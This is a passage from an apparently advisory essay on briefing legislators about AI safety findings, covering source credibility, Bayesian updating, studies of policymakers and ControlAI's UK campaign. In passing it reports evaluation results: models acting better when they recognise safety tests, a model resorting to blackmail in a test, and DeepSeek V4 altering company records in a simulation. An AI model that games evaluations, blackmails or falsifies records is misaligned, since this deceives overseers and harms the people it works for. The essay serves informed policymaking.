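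No briefer will run a survey and a trial before seeing one minister, but someone who meets fifteen legislators in a month can do a rough version of the interviews with almost no extra work by opening each meeting with the same broad question and writing down the answers. The method helps less when people understand a finding but reject it. *The Limits of Science Communication?*, a reply to Morgan and Fischhoff in Issues in Science and Technology, raises this problem for climate change denial and expresses doubt that conventional risk communication will be enough.

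### Gaps that briefers have met

Published accounts of AI briefings describe some surprising gaps in what policymakers know, though the evidence is all anecdotal. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), García Martínez recalls that parliamentarians in the early UK meetings, from late 2024, were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive people or resist shutdown.

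García Martínez also quotes an American advocate who met congressional offices. In December 2024 at least five offices, including some on the Judiciary Committee, were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In February 2025 a member of the House of Representatives did not know that people can't readily interpret how a language model works. Two months later, the director of a district office asked for materials to help explain what a data centre is.

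Both storytellers were arguing that the field needs more advocates, and surprising ignorance is more likely to be retold than competence. Neither counted the offices that already knew. The stories are also well over a year old, and a briefer should check the current law before repeating the one about whistleblowers. Still, the problem remained in mid-2026, when the head of CeSIA wrote about people in charge of AI in a government who did not know what a jailbreak is (a way of getting a model to break its rules).

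None of these gaps is about a recent research result. The surprising facts about programming and interpretability both belong at the start of the four-step chain above, and a legislator who doesn't know them will struggle with nearly everything else in AI safety.

### A scale of awareness

The head of CeSIA ranks policymakers on a four-level scale and gives rough estimates for parts of it.

| Level | The policymaker | Estimate in mid-2026 |
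|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Does not know that serious people see a big problem | At least a third of those the author has met in international forums |
| 0 | Knows that serious people see a big problem | 40 members of the US Congress are at level 0 or 1, judging by their public statements |
| 1 | Is convinced that AI poses an existential risk | Included in the 40 above |
| 2 | Actively pushes for safety | None given |
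| 3 | Pushes for safety even at some cost or alone | About three members of Congress |

The author also estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. The author runs a think tank that holds such conversations, discloses this as a conflict of interest, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. The count for Congress is the most reliable of these numbers because anyone can check public statements. The others are one person's impressions, and they support the author's case for more funding.

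Above level 0, the scale measures agreement, not knowledge. A minister who has read the arguments closely and rejected them stays at level 0, the same level as one who has seen a single headline, though the two need very different briefings. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that many people in global policy circles have heard of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work) and choose to dismiss it. If so, explaining the basics again won't help them.

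A reader of the post proposed an eight-level scale, which the post's author accepted. It separates having heard of the risk from knowing that serious people worry about it. It also separates private concern from public concern, which matters a good deal for the novelty test.

### Does repetition matter more than novelty?

The same post contains the main objection to the novelty test. It says that researchers prize novelty, but that almost the opposite works in governance, where it helps to have several people independently press the same point. On this view, a briefer who drops a finding because the minister has heard it is wrongly applying a researcher's standard. Orpheus makes the milder point that congressional staff have about 100 priorities, so exposing them to an idea again can help even if they accepted it the first time.

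CeSIA's head cites research on deep canvassing, in which campaigners hold long, personal conversations with voters at their doors. A ten-minute conversation moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Brief campaign contact had almost no effect on how people voted.

These experiments support the claim that one conversation rarely changes an attitude. They don't show that four conversations would do much better, and they tested voters' opinions, not what officials know. People can learn a fact faster than they change an attitude. One meeting seems to have been enough to surprise the parliamentarians who learned that nobody had programmed the deception. The post also cites research finding that issues need to appear repeatedly in several channels to become public priorities, and a long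 argument among advertising researchers over whether people need to see a message two, three or four times. Both concern getting attention more than conveying a fact.

Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom warn that people who repeatedly see false statements in knowledge tests may later remember them as true. A briefer who plans to repeat a finding therefore has more reason to check it first.

None of this evidence tests whether several independent experts persuade policymakers more than one does, but there is a good reason they should. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20% chance that some risk is serious, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to raise the risk if it is serious as if it isn't. One warning doubles the odds to 2 to 4, a probability of 33%. Three independent warnings multiply the original odds by eight, to 8 to 4, or 67%. If all three experts are repeating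 the same study without checking it, the minister has in effect received only one warning and should stay at 33%.

When an independent person repeats a finding the minister already knows, the minister still learns something new, which is that this person has also examined it and agrees. Saying "You'll have seen the blackmail study; another team has since rerun it and got a different result" takes ten seconds and also tells the minister something new, while spending another five minutes describing the original study doesn't.

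This also counts somewhat against the post's own advice. Its author wants advocates to agree on a common demand because politicians find a united voice harder to ignore. That may work politically, but a minister who knows the groups coordinated has less reason to treat their agreement as evidence.

### When everyone knows but nobody says so

A finding that every legislator has heard and believes may still be worth stating if they have not heard it together. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Private briefings can inform every legislator of a fact without letting any of them know that the others know it too.

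Ten legislators on a committee might each learn in private that AI models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test. Each would like to ask the minister about it at a hearing, but only if at least five colleagues would understand the question, for fear of looking like a crank. None of them asks, because none knows that the others have learned it too. Another private briefing would not change this. If a witness states the finding at a public hearing with all ten present, they learn nothing new about AI, but each now knows that the other nine have heard it, so any of them can ask.

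Advocates can have the same problem. The head of CeSIA describes a joint submission that about ten organisations prepared for an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for limits on AI, but the final text named no specific risk because they feared that officials would dismiss the submission if they disagreed with a risk it named. Officials could not have learned from it that these groups took catastrophic risk seriously, and CeSIA declined to sign it.

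ControlAI's UK campaign aims to create common knowledge, so it asks parliamentarians to support a statement publicly. García Martínez reports that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, partly because taking a stance felt riskier for them. The number of supporters then grew steadily to between 40 and 50, and faster after that, as supporters introduced colleagues and MPs saw people they trusted taking part. By February 2026 it had passed 100.

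That pattern is consistent with legislators waiting for one another, but it doesn't prove that they were. García Martínez also credits emails from constituents, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. Introductions alone could have sped up recruitment, even if every new supporter was hearing about the risk for the first time.

A briefer can find out which situation applies by asking the legislator, "Do your colleagues know this?" If the legislator knows the finding but doesn't know whether anyone else does, explaining it again in private has little value, but mentioning it at the next public hearing may be well worthwhile.

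## Judging whether the policymaker will believe it

Few ministers or legislators can check an experiment themselves, so when a briefer reports one, they mostly judge the briefer. Source credibility is how much an audience believes that a speaker knows the subject and shares the audience's interests. A briefer who lacks credibility may fail to persuade policymakers even when the research is excellent.

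### How far a report should move someone

Suppose an official thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and a speaker then says it is true. How much the official should change that estimate depends on how likely the speaker would be to say so if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false.

Suppose an official gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, then hears it from a speaker who would report it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Out of 1,000 such claims, about 100 would be true, and the speaker would report 90 of them. The speaker would also report 540 of the 900 false ones. Since 90 of the 630 reports would be true, hearing the report should raise the official's estimate only from 10% to about 14%.

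A more careful speaker would also report the claim 90% of the time if it were true, but only 10% of the time if it were false. This speaker reports 90 true claims and 90 false ones, so the official should think the claim is 50% likely to be true. Both speakers report true claims equally often, so the careful one is more convincing only because he or she reports fewer false ones.

The same calculation is quicker with odds, as in the example of the minister who heard three warnings. The official starts with odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies the 1 by the ratio of the two reporting rates. The table also includes a company that reports a fault in its own product. All the rates are invented.

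| Speaker | Reports it if true | Reports it if false | Ratio | Official moves from 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Careful expert | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Company admitting a fault | 50% | 2% | 25 | 74% |

The company hides half of its real faults, but it is still the most convincing of the three when it reports one, because companies rarely invent faults in their own products. That is why Anthropic's admission that Claude Haiku 4.5 often recognised its safety tests deserved a lot of weight.

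A report can be useful without fully convincing an official. The £1 million measure in the earlier example was worth taking at any chance above 0.1%, so an official whose estimate has moved only to 14% has ample reason to take it. The test is therefore whether the official will believe the finding enough for the decision at hand. Officials can also believe a finding too strongly. A minister who trusts an adviser completely may treat a preliminary result as settled, and the adviser then has to explain that it is still uncertain.

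### Knowledge and common interest

The rates in the table reflect the official's opinion of the speaker, which may be wrong. If the official mistakes a careful expert for an enthusiast, the expert will move the official only to 14%. Lupia likewise says, in a talk transcribed in Solving for Pattern's *Arthur Lupia* (2012), that an audience bestows credibility.

Lupia's two conditions for being believed are that the audience sees the speaker as knowledgeable and as sharing its interests. Each condition makes the audience expect fewer false claims. A speaker who lacks knowledge passes on false claims by mistake, and one with different interests may pass them on because they are useful. Neither condition is enough alone. A tobacco company's chemists knew a great deal about cigarettes, but policymakers had reason to doubt them because the company had an interest in selling cigarettes.

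Credibility in one field also doesn't carry over to another. Most people think Mercedes makes good cars, Lupia says, but few would buy a Mercedes breakfast cereal. When faith leaders asked how to write a sermon about climate change, Lupia advised them not to, because their congregations did not regard them as scientists. They could instead take a sermon on responsibility and stewardship that their congregations already accepted and add, at its high point, that people are also responsible for the climate.

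A minister may believe everything an AI researcher says about how models behaved in tests, yet give no special weight to the researcher's view of what a licensing law would do to small companies. The minister would be right, and a researcher who presents the results and the opinion in the same tone may make the minister trust the results less. Even within science, credibility seems to vary by topic. *There is not one public* cites a study in which the link between scientists' perceived competence and public support for research differed across genetic modification, nuclear energy, climate change and self-driving cars.

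Honest speakers can influence how an audience sees them. In *Leveraging scientific credibility about Arctic sea ice trends*, a paper on a subject that divides American voters, Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Bruce Hardy advise scientists to avoid advocacy, rely on sources that both conservatives and liberals respect, and explain how they reached their conclusion. Showing the reasoning helps because it gives the audience something to judge besides the speaker. A campaign group can follow most of this advice but can't give up advocacy.

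García Martínez, who does campaign, recommends showing competence rather than confidence. In Parliament, where people are constantly trying to influence legislators, sounding sure is easy and often suspect. Briefers are more disarming when they say that a question falls outside their field, are open about how certain a claim is, and know the details their audience expects them to know. This should work for the reason given in the table. A briefer who sometimes answers "I don't know" or "No, that story is exaggerated" shows that he or she doesn't pass on everything that helps the cause.

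García Martínez also warns against changing the message to please one party, because colleagues tell each other what they heard. A legislator who learns that another office was told a different story has good reason to doubt both versions.

### Whether officials update this way

The arithmetic describes how an official should respond to evidence. Experiments on how officials actually respond have had mixed results.

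Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied 400 people connected with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, recruited mostly at workshops and the banks' headquarters. Only 21% were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. Senior officials may rely on people like these to brief them.

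Participants estimated how far a programme, such as cash payments to families, would raise school enrolment from 90%. They assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects, which showed what they expected and how sure they were. They then imagined seeing the results of two new studies. The experiment randomly varied whether these included a result two percentage points better or worse than the participant's own estimate, and whether the results came with narrow confidence intervals (ranges that show how precise a result is), wide ones or none. Participants then gave their estimates again.

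In the standard theory, people move from their old estimate towards the new result by a fraction, k:

k = (variance of the old belief) ÷ (variance of the old belief + variance of the new result)

Variance measures uncertainty, so people should move further when they were unsure before and when the new result is precise. Someone who expects a gain of 2 points and sees a study that found 4 should move halfway, to 3, if the study is as uncertain as the old belief. If the study's confidence interval is twice as wide, its variance is four times as large, k falls from a half to a fifth, and the new estimate should be 2.4. A person who moves to about 2.7 in both cases overreacts to the less precise study and underreacts to the more precise one.

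Vivalt and Coville found that participants changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad. The median policymaker reacted as though the results were about half a percentage point better than they were, though this estimate fell just short of statistical significance. Participants also paid too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals, but the evidence for this is noisier and reached significance in only one of the three main comparisons.

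Neither bias was enormous. Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant who reads six studies of a programme. This person would expect a gain of 4.5 points, while an unbiased reader would expect 4.1. They would also be 95% sure that the effect lay within a range 2.2 points wide, when the range should have been 3.2. Overconfidence was therefore a bigger problem than optimism. However, people updated less regularly than the simulation suggests, and the theory describes many of them badly. Only 55% of the responses gave a value of k between 0 and 1. In the rest, people moved away from the new evidence or overshot it.

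When real money was at stake, participants took more notice of uncertainty. They divided a small fund between cash payments, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Wide confidence intervals cut the share for cash payments by 8.4 percentage points, slightly more than the 7.1 points that better results added.

Vivalt and Coville found that policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how they updated their beliefs. Vivalt and Coville suggest that policymakers hold different beliefs mainly because they have seen different evidence. If so, showing them evidence is worthwhile. Participants also responded better to sample sizes than to the equivalent confidence intervals, so a briefer should probably say "20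 runs" and give the interval only in the written version.

All this concerned aid programmes, about which most participants had no strong political feelings. Danish politicians did worse on a subject on which they held political attitudes. In *The role of evidence in politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues ran survey experiments with 954 of them to study motivated reasoning, the use of information to reach a conclusion one already favours. The politicians saw performance figures for two suppliers of a public service and said which had done better, a question with only one correct answer.

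The researchers expected politicians to reject evidence that conflicted with their attitudes, but to read evidence more accurately when they had more of it. To test whether more evidence helped, they gave some politicians extra figures while keeping the gap between the suppliers the same. The politicians' attitudes did distort their answers. Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports this pattern in all three cases the researchers tried, and largely the same results among ordinary voters. The extra figures did not make the politicians' readings more accurate, and according to a summary by PoliSciData, a site with teaching materials on political analysis, they strengthened the bias.

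This is a harder problem than a lack of source credibility. A politician who misreads the figures makes the mistake before considering whether to trust the source, so a more credible speaker with the same figures might fare no better. It is also a reason for a briefer who meets resistance not to add a fourth and fifth study. Finding out which attitude is behind the resistance, and whether the finding really conflicts with it, may work better. A legislator who dislikes regulation may hear "this model failed a safety test" as "we need a new agency", and may accept the test result once the briefer has separated the two claims.

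AI may provoke less of this than older disputes do. García Martínez expected British parties to react differently from one another but found that party mattered less than personal background, such as a computer science degree or a child who works in technology. This is one campaigner's impression, and positions could harden as more laws come to a vote.

Schiff and Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, ran one of the few experiments on legislators and AI. In late 2021 they worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator received one of six messages at random. Some messages told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. A comparison group received only basic facts about the think tank.

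Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely to engage than the comparison group, and those who received expert information were about as likely to engage as those who received a story. Messages about ethics worked as well as messages about the economy with legislators of both parties. Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI engaged significantly more.

Schiff and Schiff say the stories were as "persuasive" as the expert information, but they measured whether legislators clicked on a link or signed up for or attended a webinar. Those actions show interest, and a legislator can click on a story without believing it. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT appeared, when a message about AI was more of a novelty. The experiment shows that a briefer loses no attention by opening with a true story, but it gives no reason to expect that legislators will believe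 the story.

### The 2023 statement and its signatories

ControlAI's briefings contain a good example of how to make a claim more believable by honest means. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run leading AI companies.

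García Martínez compares two ways to open a briefing. One is to assert that AI poses an extinction risk. The listener asks "How so?", and García Martínez admits to lacking the authority to answer convincingly alone. The other is to say who signed the statement on that risk and hand over the list. Parliamentarians scan the names, and some remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates," so the claim now comes from someone they have heard of.

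A legislator would expect a campaigner against AI risk to warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, so in the table's terms the warning has a ratio close to 1. The head of an AI company has less reason to warn that the company's own product could cause extinction, so that warning should have a higher ratio. The method is honest because the legislator can check the list and because García Martínez doesn't claim anyone else's expertise.

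Some parliamentarians object that the company heads are exaggerating AI's power to attract investment. If so, their warnings are no longer against their interest and the ratio falls. García Martínez replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. These are good replies because they point to people who were willing to make sacrifices to give their warnings, but they do less to support the testimony of the company heads.

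A briefer should also mention the list's other limits. It shows that many leading experts take the risk seriously, but this is an opinion, not a finding, and the list doesn't show how large they think the risk is. It also leaves out prominent researchers who disagree, such as Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are greatly overblown. A legislator who is impressed by Bill Gates's signature may be responding to his fame rather than to relevant expertise, since he is known for building a software company, not for studying whether AI can be controlled.

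A briefer also should not count the same warning twice. García Martínez also quotes a speech in which Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. A backbencher in the same party may find a minister the most credible source. But Kyle was drawing on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, and Bengio had signed the 2023 statement. A legislator who hears about the statement, the report and the speech has therefore heard fewer than three independent judgments.

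### One in three

By May 2025, one in three lawmakers briefed by ControlAI had publicly backed its campaign statement, but this share doesn't measure how often a well-sourced briefing convinces lawmakers.

ControlAI's briefings had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the same lawmakers would have backed the statement after reading a one-page letter, or after a briefing that opened with the bare assertion. ControlAI could have compared openings by choosing one at random for each meeting. The lawmakers had also selected themselves by agreeing to a meeting.

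The campaign statement's wording also matters. It opens by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for making the risk of extinction a priority, which a legislator can accept as fact without sharing their fear. It then makes its own claim, that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) would compromise national and global security. It also calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation, which could be someone's main reason for signing.

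By February 2026, García Martínez had briefed 126 parliamentarians directly and the campaign had about 100 supporters. Some of those supporters may have come through colleagues instead of a briefing, so the briefings' success rate may be lower than the figure of about 80% these numbers suggest.

When ControlAI first showed its statement to several MPs and staff, they all said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The campaign proved them wrong, and no comparison group is needed to show this. Insiders' guesses about what politicians will never accept deserve some doubt, especially since briefers often leave things out because of them.

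### Claims that are important and hard to believe

Sometimes a briefer is convinced that a claim is true and important but expects the policymaker to reject it. The best-known dispute over what to do in that situation is about forecasts of human extinction from AI. Forecasts need more argument than findings do, but a briefer with an unwelcome finding faces the same choice.

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2025 that people who brief politicians should state their main concern plainly. He thinks many of them are motivated by fear of superintelligence but talk about something they consider more palatable, such as criminals using AI to make biological weapons. Soares considers this a serious mistake. He argues that the milder subject is often no more convincing and takes up the time available. A politician who had begun to worry about superintelligence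 may also conclude that the experts aren't worried, and listeners can often tell when a speaker is holding something back.

Soares suspects that these speakers mistake their own discomfort for the audience's likely reaction. A speaker who is visibly embarrassed to mention extinction will probably get a poor reception, and may wrongly blame the claim itself.

His evidence is mostly personal. He has met congressional staff since mid-2023 and found them more receptive than he expected. At a dinner in Washington in late 2024, plain talk about the danger was so well received that other guests told him afterwards they were surprised. These are an advocate's anecdotes about meetings that went well, and his listeners may have been polite rather than convinced. ControlAI's hundred signatures are better evidence for the same point, because signing carried some risk for the politicians.

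Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected to Soares's advice to share such concerns as if they were obvious. He argued that listeners relax when a speaker seems to understand what they currently believe. If a speaker treats a disputed claim as obvious, listeners wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are stupid, and they find it harder to say, "Actually, that's not obvious. Why do you think so?" Shlegeris recommends stating the concern plainly while acknowledging that much of it may not be obvious to the listener.

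Making a claim that an official finds implausible can reduce their trust in the speaker. Suppose the official gives the claim a 1% chance of being true, and thinks the speaker is equally likely to be the careful expert from the table or an alarmist who makes such claims 90% of the time whether or not they are true. By the official's estimate, a careful expert would make the claim only about 11% of the time (0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 10%), while an alarmist would make it 90% of the time. After hearing it, the official should lower the probability that the speaker is a careful expert from 50% to 11%, and raise the probability that the claim is true only from 1% to about 2%.

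If the official had initially given the claim a 50% chance, hearing it would have lowered their estimate of the chance that the speaker is careful only to 36%. A speaker making the same claim loses much more trust when the audience has seen less of the evidence. Sounding certain doesn't help, because an alarmist would sound certain too.

Gradual explanation helps the official follow, but the best argument for it is that it protects trust. Each step the official accepts makes the conclusion seem less improbable, so the speaker loses less trust by stating it. García Martínez likewise thinks it is abrupt to bring up AI escaping human control before explaining how such systems work.

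Soares and Shlegeris disagree less than they first appear to. Soares replied that he did not want anyone to pretend that a claim was obvious. He worried about experts who dither over whether the chance of disaster is 25% or 90% when an official asks how bad things look. The official hears only vagueness, although both numbers are appalling. A better answer would give the range and add that even the low end is far above the risk people accept from other technologies. Shlegeris doubted that such dithering does much damage.

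Another participant in the discussion raised a difficulty that better wording can't remove. Someone who holds the 25% view can't honestly tell an official that AI development should simply stop, because on that view some ways of stopping it might make things much worse. But this is a difficulty with recommending a policy, and a briefer who aims to inform can report the 25% and let the official decide what to do about it.

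They disagreed more sharply about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares thought the bill should have named the extinction threat openly. Shlegeris answered that a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack and asked who would have switched to supporting it. Soares recalled thinking at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but would help the public conversation more. The case for plain speaking is stronger in a briefing, which can succeed by shifting one person's view a little, than in a bill, which needs a majority on a particular day.

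ControlAI's meetings combine the two approaches. Its briefers present the extinction claim near the beginning, attributing it to people better placed to make it, and then explain step by step how AI systems work. This avoids much of the loss of trust in the example above, because the legislator doesn't have to decide whether García Martínez is an alarmist. Nobody has tested this order against a slower one, but it seems the best default when credible people have already made the claim in public. When the legislator would have only the briefer's word for the claim, building up to it is safer.

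### Postponing a claim or hiding it

A briefer who builds up slowly may run out of time before reaching the conclusion, and the official will then draw one from what the briefer left out. The careful expert described earlier reports a claim 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. If this expert had the chance to mention the claim and didn't, an official who thought it was 10% likely should now think it is about 1% likely. So an expert who fears loss of control but talks for 45 minutes about biological weapons has probably made the official less worried about loss of control.

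The briefer can prevent this by saying, "There is a larger risk that worries me more, but it needs some background, and I'd like to come back to it." The official then knows that the larger claim exists and can ask to hear it immediately. This also addresses another of Soares's worries, that a politician told only about the milder risk will be exasperated when the same adviser returns a year later to say that everyone may die.

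Postponing a claim becomes hiding it when the official has to decide without it. A briefer can reasonably leave a difficult finding for a second meeting in March if the vote is in June, but if the vote is tomorrow, waiting withholds the finding, even if the briefer plans to share it later. The briefer also can't postpone the finding when asked about it directly. If a legislator asks, "Is that the worst of it?" and the briefer thinks it isn't, the briefer has to say so, even if the legislator won't believe the answer.

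## Judging whether knowing it would help

A policymaker can believe a sound, new finding and still do what they would have done anyway. To apply the benefit test, a briefer has to work out whether the finding would lead to a better decision. Decision analysts have a method for quantifying the improvement.

### What a piece of information is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding with a piece of information rather than without it. Suppose a country faces a 10% chance of a harm that would cost it £100 million, and a rule costing £15 million would prevent that harm. The expected loss without the rule is £10 million, which is less than the rule costs, so the official in charge does not adopt the rule.

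Suppose researchers could run a study first. There is a 20% chance that the result will be alarming and raise the official's estimate to 40%, and an 80% chance that it will be reassuring and lower the estimate to 2.5%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 10%, the official's current estimate. They have to, because an official who expected the study to raise the estimate on average should have raised it already.

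| What the official has learned | Chance of harm | Expected loss without the rule | Cost with the rule | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 10% | 10 | 15 | No rule |
| The alarming result | 40% | 40 | 15 | Rule |
| The reassuring result | 2.5% | 2.5 | 15 | No rule |

With the study, the official pays 15 a fifth of the time and expects to lose 2.5 the rest of the time, for an average loss of 5 (0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2.5). Without it, the expected loss is 10, so the study is worth 5. Even a study that showed for certain whether the harm was coming would be worth only 8.5, because the official would still have to pay for the rule in the 10% of cases that needed it.

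Another study could move the estimated chance of harm only to 8% or 12%. The rule is worth adopting only if that chance is above 15%, so neither result would change the decision, and even an excellent study would be of no use to this official.

The result is usually already known by the time a briefer gets involved. The alarming result is then worth 25 to this official, who pays 15 for the rule instead of facing an expected loss of 40. The reassuring result is worth nothing, because the official was not going to act anyway. For another official who has read a frightening headline and is about to pass the rule, the alarming result changes nothing, but the reassuring one saves 12.5, the cost of the rule minus the remaining expected loss.

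The value of a finding therefore depends on what the listener was about to do. A briefer who thinks an official is equally likely to lean either way should value the alarming result at 12.5 and the reassuring one at 6.25, so either would be worth raising in the meeting.

The value of a claim also depends on who makes it. The enthusiast in the earlier example would leave this official with an estimate of 14%, just short of the 15% that would justify the rule, so hearing the claim from the enthusiast is worth nothing here. Hearing it from the careful expert is worth a great deal, because it would leave the official at 50%.

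Real briefers hardly ever have numbers like these, but they can often tell roughly where the threshold lies and whether a finding could move anyone across it.

### The surgical risks that patients most need to hear

Doctors also have to choose which findings to communicate, and they can be held liable for leaving out the wrong ones. About half of US states require doctors to tell patients whatever is "material" to their decision, while the others require whatever doctors in that specialty customarily say, Fischhoff explains in a chapter of the 2011 FDA guide *Communicating Risks and Benefits*. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Medical Informed Consent Doctrine*, Merz (1991) examined how courts had applied such duties and found it hard to separate what doctors must disclose from what they need not. This uncertainty may tempt doctors to list everything.

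In 1993, Merz, Fischhoff and two colleagues proposed a better test, which counts a risk as material if learning about it would change many patients' decisions. They tried it on carotid endarterectomy, surgery that clears the artery leading to the brain to prevent strokes. *Need to Know* (Fischhoff, 2000) describes how the analysis worked.

1. The researchers simulated a population of patients who varied in their physical condition and in how much they minded each possible outcome. All of them would have been better off with the operation if it carried no risks.
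2. For each patient, they calculated the expected benefit of the operation while ignoring every risk.
3. They added the probability of one complication and calculated the benefit again.
4. If the benefit had become negative, that patient should decline the operation on learning of the risk.

Learning the risk of death would lead 15% of the simulated patients to decline. The figure was 5% for stroke, 3% for facial paralysis and 1.1% for a heart attack, and none of the other nine risks reached 1%. Broken teeth would change the decision of one patient in 10,000. A doctor who explained only death, stroke and facial paralysis would cover nearly all the risks that would change many patients' decisions.

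Facial paralysis ranked above a heart attack, which a doctor ranking complications by danger would probably not have guessed. Fischhoff adds that candidates for this operation already live with the possibility of death and stroke, so a doctor with little time could spend it explaining what facial paralysis is like. The novelty test therefore changes the order that the benefit test produced.

The patients were simulated, so the ranking is only as reliable as the researchers' assumptions about health and preferences. The method also started with patients who would all choose surgery if it were safe, so it could only find reasons to decline. That suits a doctor's duty to warn, but a briefer who used the same method for a proposed AI law, starting with legislators who all supported it, would list only findings against the law. The briefer would also need to start with legislators who opposed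 the law and look for findings that might change their minds.

Fischhoff also writes in the FDA guide that, for transparency, doctors should not hide the lesser risks. This is another reason for someone briefing policymakers to keep a longer written version ready.

### Matching a finding to a decision

Nobody will simulate a minister, but a briefer can get much of the benefit by answering four questions before the meeting.

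1. Which decision is open?
2. Who has the power to make it?
3. By what date?
4. What would the policymaker do differently after learning the finding?

*The decision maker's lament* (2024) recommends that decision makers ask themselves similar questions before a scientific result arrives, including whether it bears on the decision they have not yet made and whether it will come in time.

Suppose a legislator sits on a committee that will vote on a bill allowing AI companies to demonstrate safety by publishing test scores. A researcher could tell the legislator that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse on the blackmail test when researchers suppressed its signs of recognising that it was being tested. That could lead the legislator to propose an amendment requiring testers to check for this effect. The researcher could instead report that DeepSeek V4 altered a company's records in a simulation, which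 is more startling but has little bearing on the bill. The DeepSeek result would be more useful if the committee were deciding whether public bodies may use AI agents to keep their accounts.

Briefers with a large problem to explain can easily forget to ask what the policymaker has the power to do. García Martínez was halfway through an explanation when a parliamentarian interrupted with "Alright, but what can I do about it?" and complained of going home very aware but with no idea what to do next. García Martínez observes that a single lawmaker can press for a better bus service but has no means of steering the development of superintelligence. Since that meeting, García Martínez has brought up possible next steps much earlier.

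A campaigner can answer the parliamentarian with a request. Someone who only wants to inform can instead go through what a member has the power to do, such as questioning a minister, proposing an amendment or calling a witness, and explain which findings are relevant to each. Looking up those powers beforehand would be better still, because they affect which part of the explanation is worth giving.

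Even a vital finding can be useless if it arrives too late. Fischhoff describes a project to improve public warnings about *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that survives most water treatment and killed about 100 people in an outbreak in Milwaukee in the 1990s. When the researchers modelled an outbreak, they found that laboratories took so long to grow the parasite that the outbreak would probably have peaked or ended before anyone detected its source. A notice telling people to boil their water would come too late to protect the most vulnerable, even if everyone received and followed it. Fischhoff suggests routinely giving those people bottled water and spending the money for warnings on faster tests.

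The slow test results could still help citizens decide whether to pay for better filtration before the next outbreak. Similarly, a briefer who misses the vote on an AI law may still be in time to inform the regulations that implement it, which officials often write afterwards. That may require presenting a different finding to a different person.

A briefer judging what a finding would change should allow for people following advice only in part. Fischhoff gives the example of paint stripper that releases harmful fumes. In a small room, opening the windows fully reduces exposure about as much as taking every recommended break. But opening the windows partway helps much more than taking some of the breaks, so a label should stress the windows. Likewise, a finding may be worth more if it leads to a measure that still works when a ministry carries out only half of it.

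### Findings that serve no current decision

Briefers who present only what a current decision requires will not warn about problems that governments have not yet considered. Roussos (2023), in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, points out that scientists discovered climate change and then lobbied politicians to take it seriously. Waiting for a decision to come up also lets other people, including company lobbyists, determine which decisions governments consider.

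ControlAI deliberately began by making parliamentarians aware of the subject and moved on to specific policies as they learned more. García Martínez reports that MPs called for a ban on superintelligence in debates in December 2025, and that the House of Lords debated an international moratorium the following month. ControlAI can't show that its briefings caused this, but legislators were by then discussing an option that many had probably never heard of a year earlier.

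Fischhoff and Davis (2014), in *Communicating scientific uncertainty*, explain that people need different information when they are waiting for a signal to act (such as evacuating before a hurricane), choosing among fixed options (such as medical treatments), or learning enough to create options (such as ways to regulate nanotechnology). The arithmetic about the rule costing 15 suits a choice among fixed options, but it can't put a value on a finding that leads someone to think of a better rule.

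Roussos illustrates this with London's flood defences. Suppose the present Thames Barrier is safe if the sea rises by less than 30 cm, and one possible replacement would cope with a rise of up to 70 cm. An official who hears only that the rise will exceed 30 cm knows that London needs a new barrier. Hearing that it might exceed 70 cm gives the official a reason to ask engineers for a taller, more expensive design that nobody had been considering.

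Early warnings can also deserve attention when the danger is unlikely. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a 2005 survey in which most of the public health experts gave bird flu around a 10% chance of beginning to spread efficiently between people within three years. That was ample reason for concern, since experts expected such a virus to kill about 15% of those who caught it.

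The technology experts in the survey, who had come to discuss how to keep society running in a pandemic, gave higher probabilities. According to the article, they had probably noticed how worried the health experts were and assumed the danger was likely. None of the extensive press coverage gave the probability. An early warning should include a probability if anyone has estimated one, because officials who take concern to mean a 70% chance will feel misled when nothing happens.

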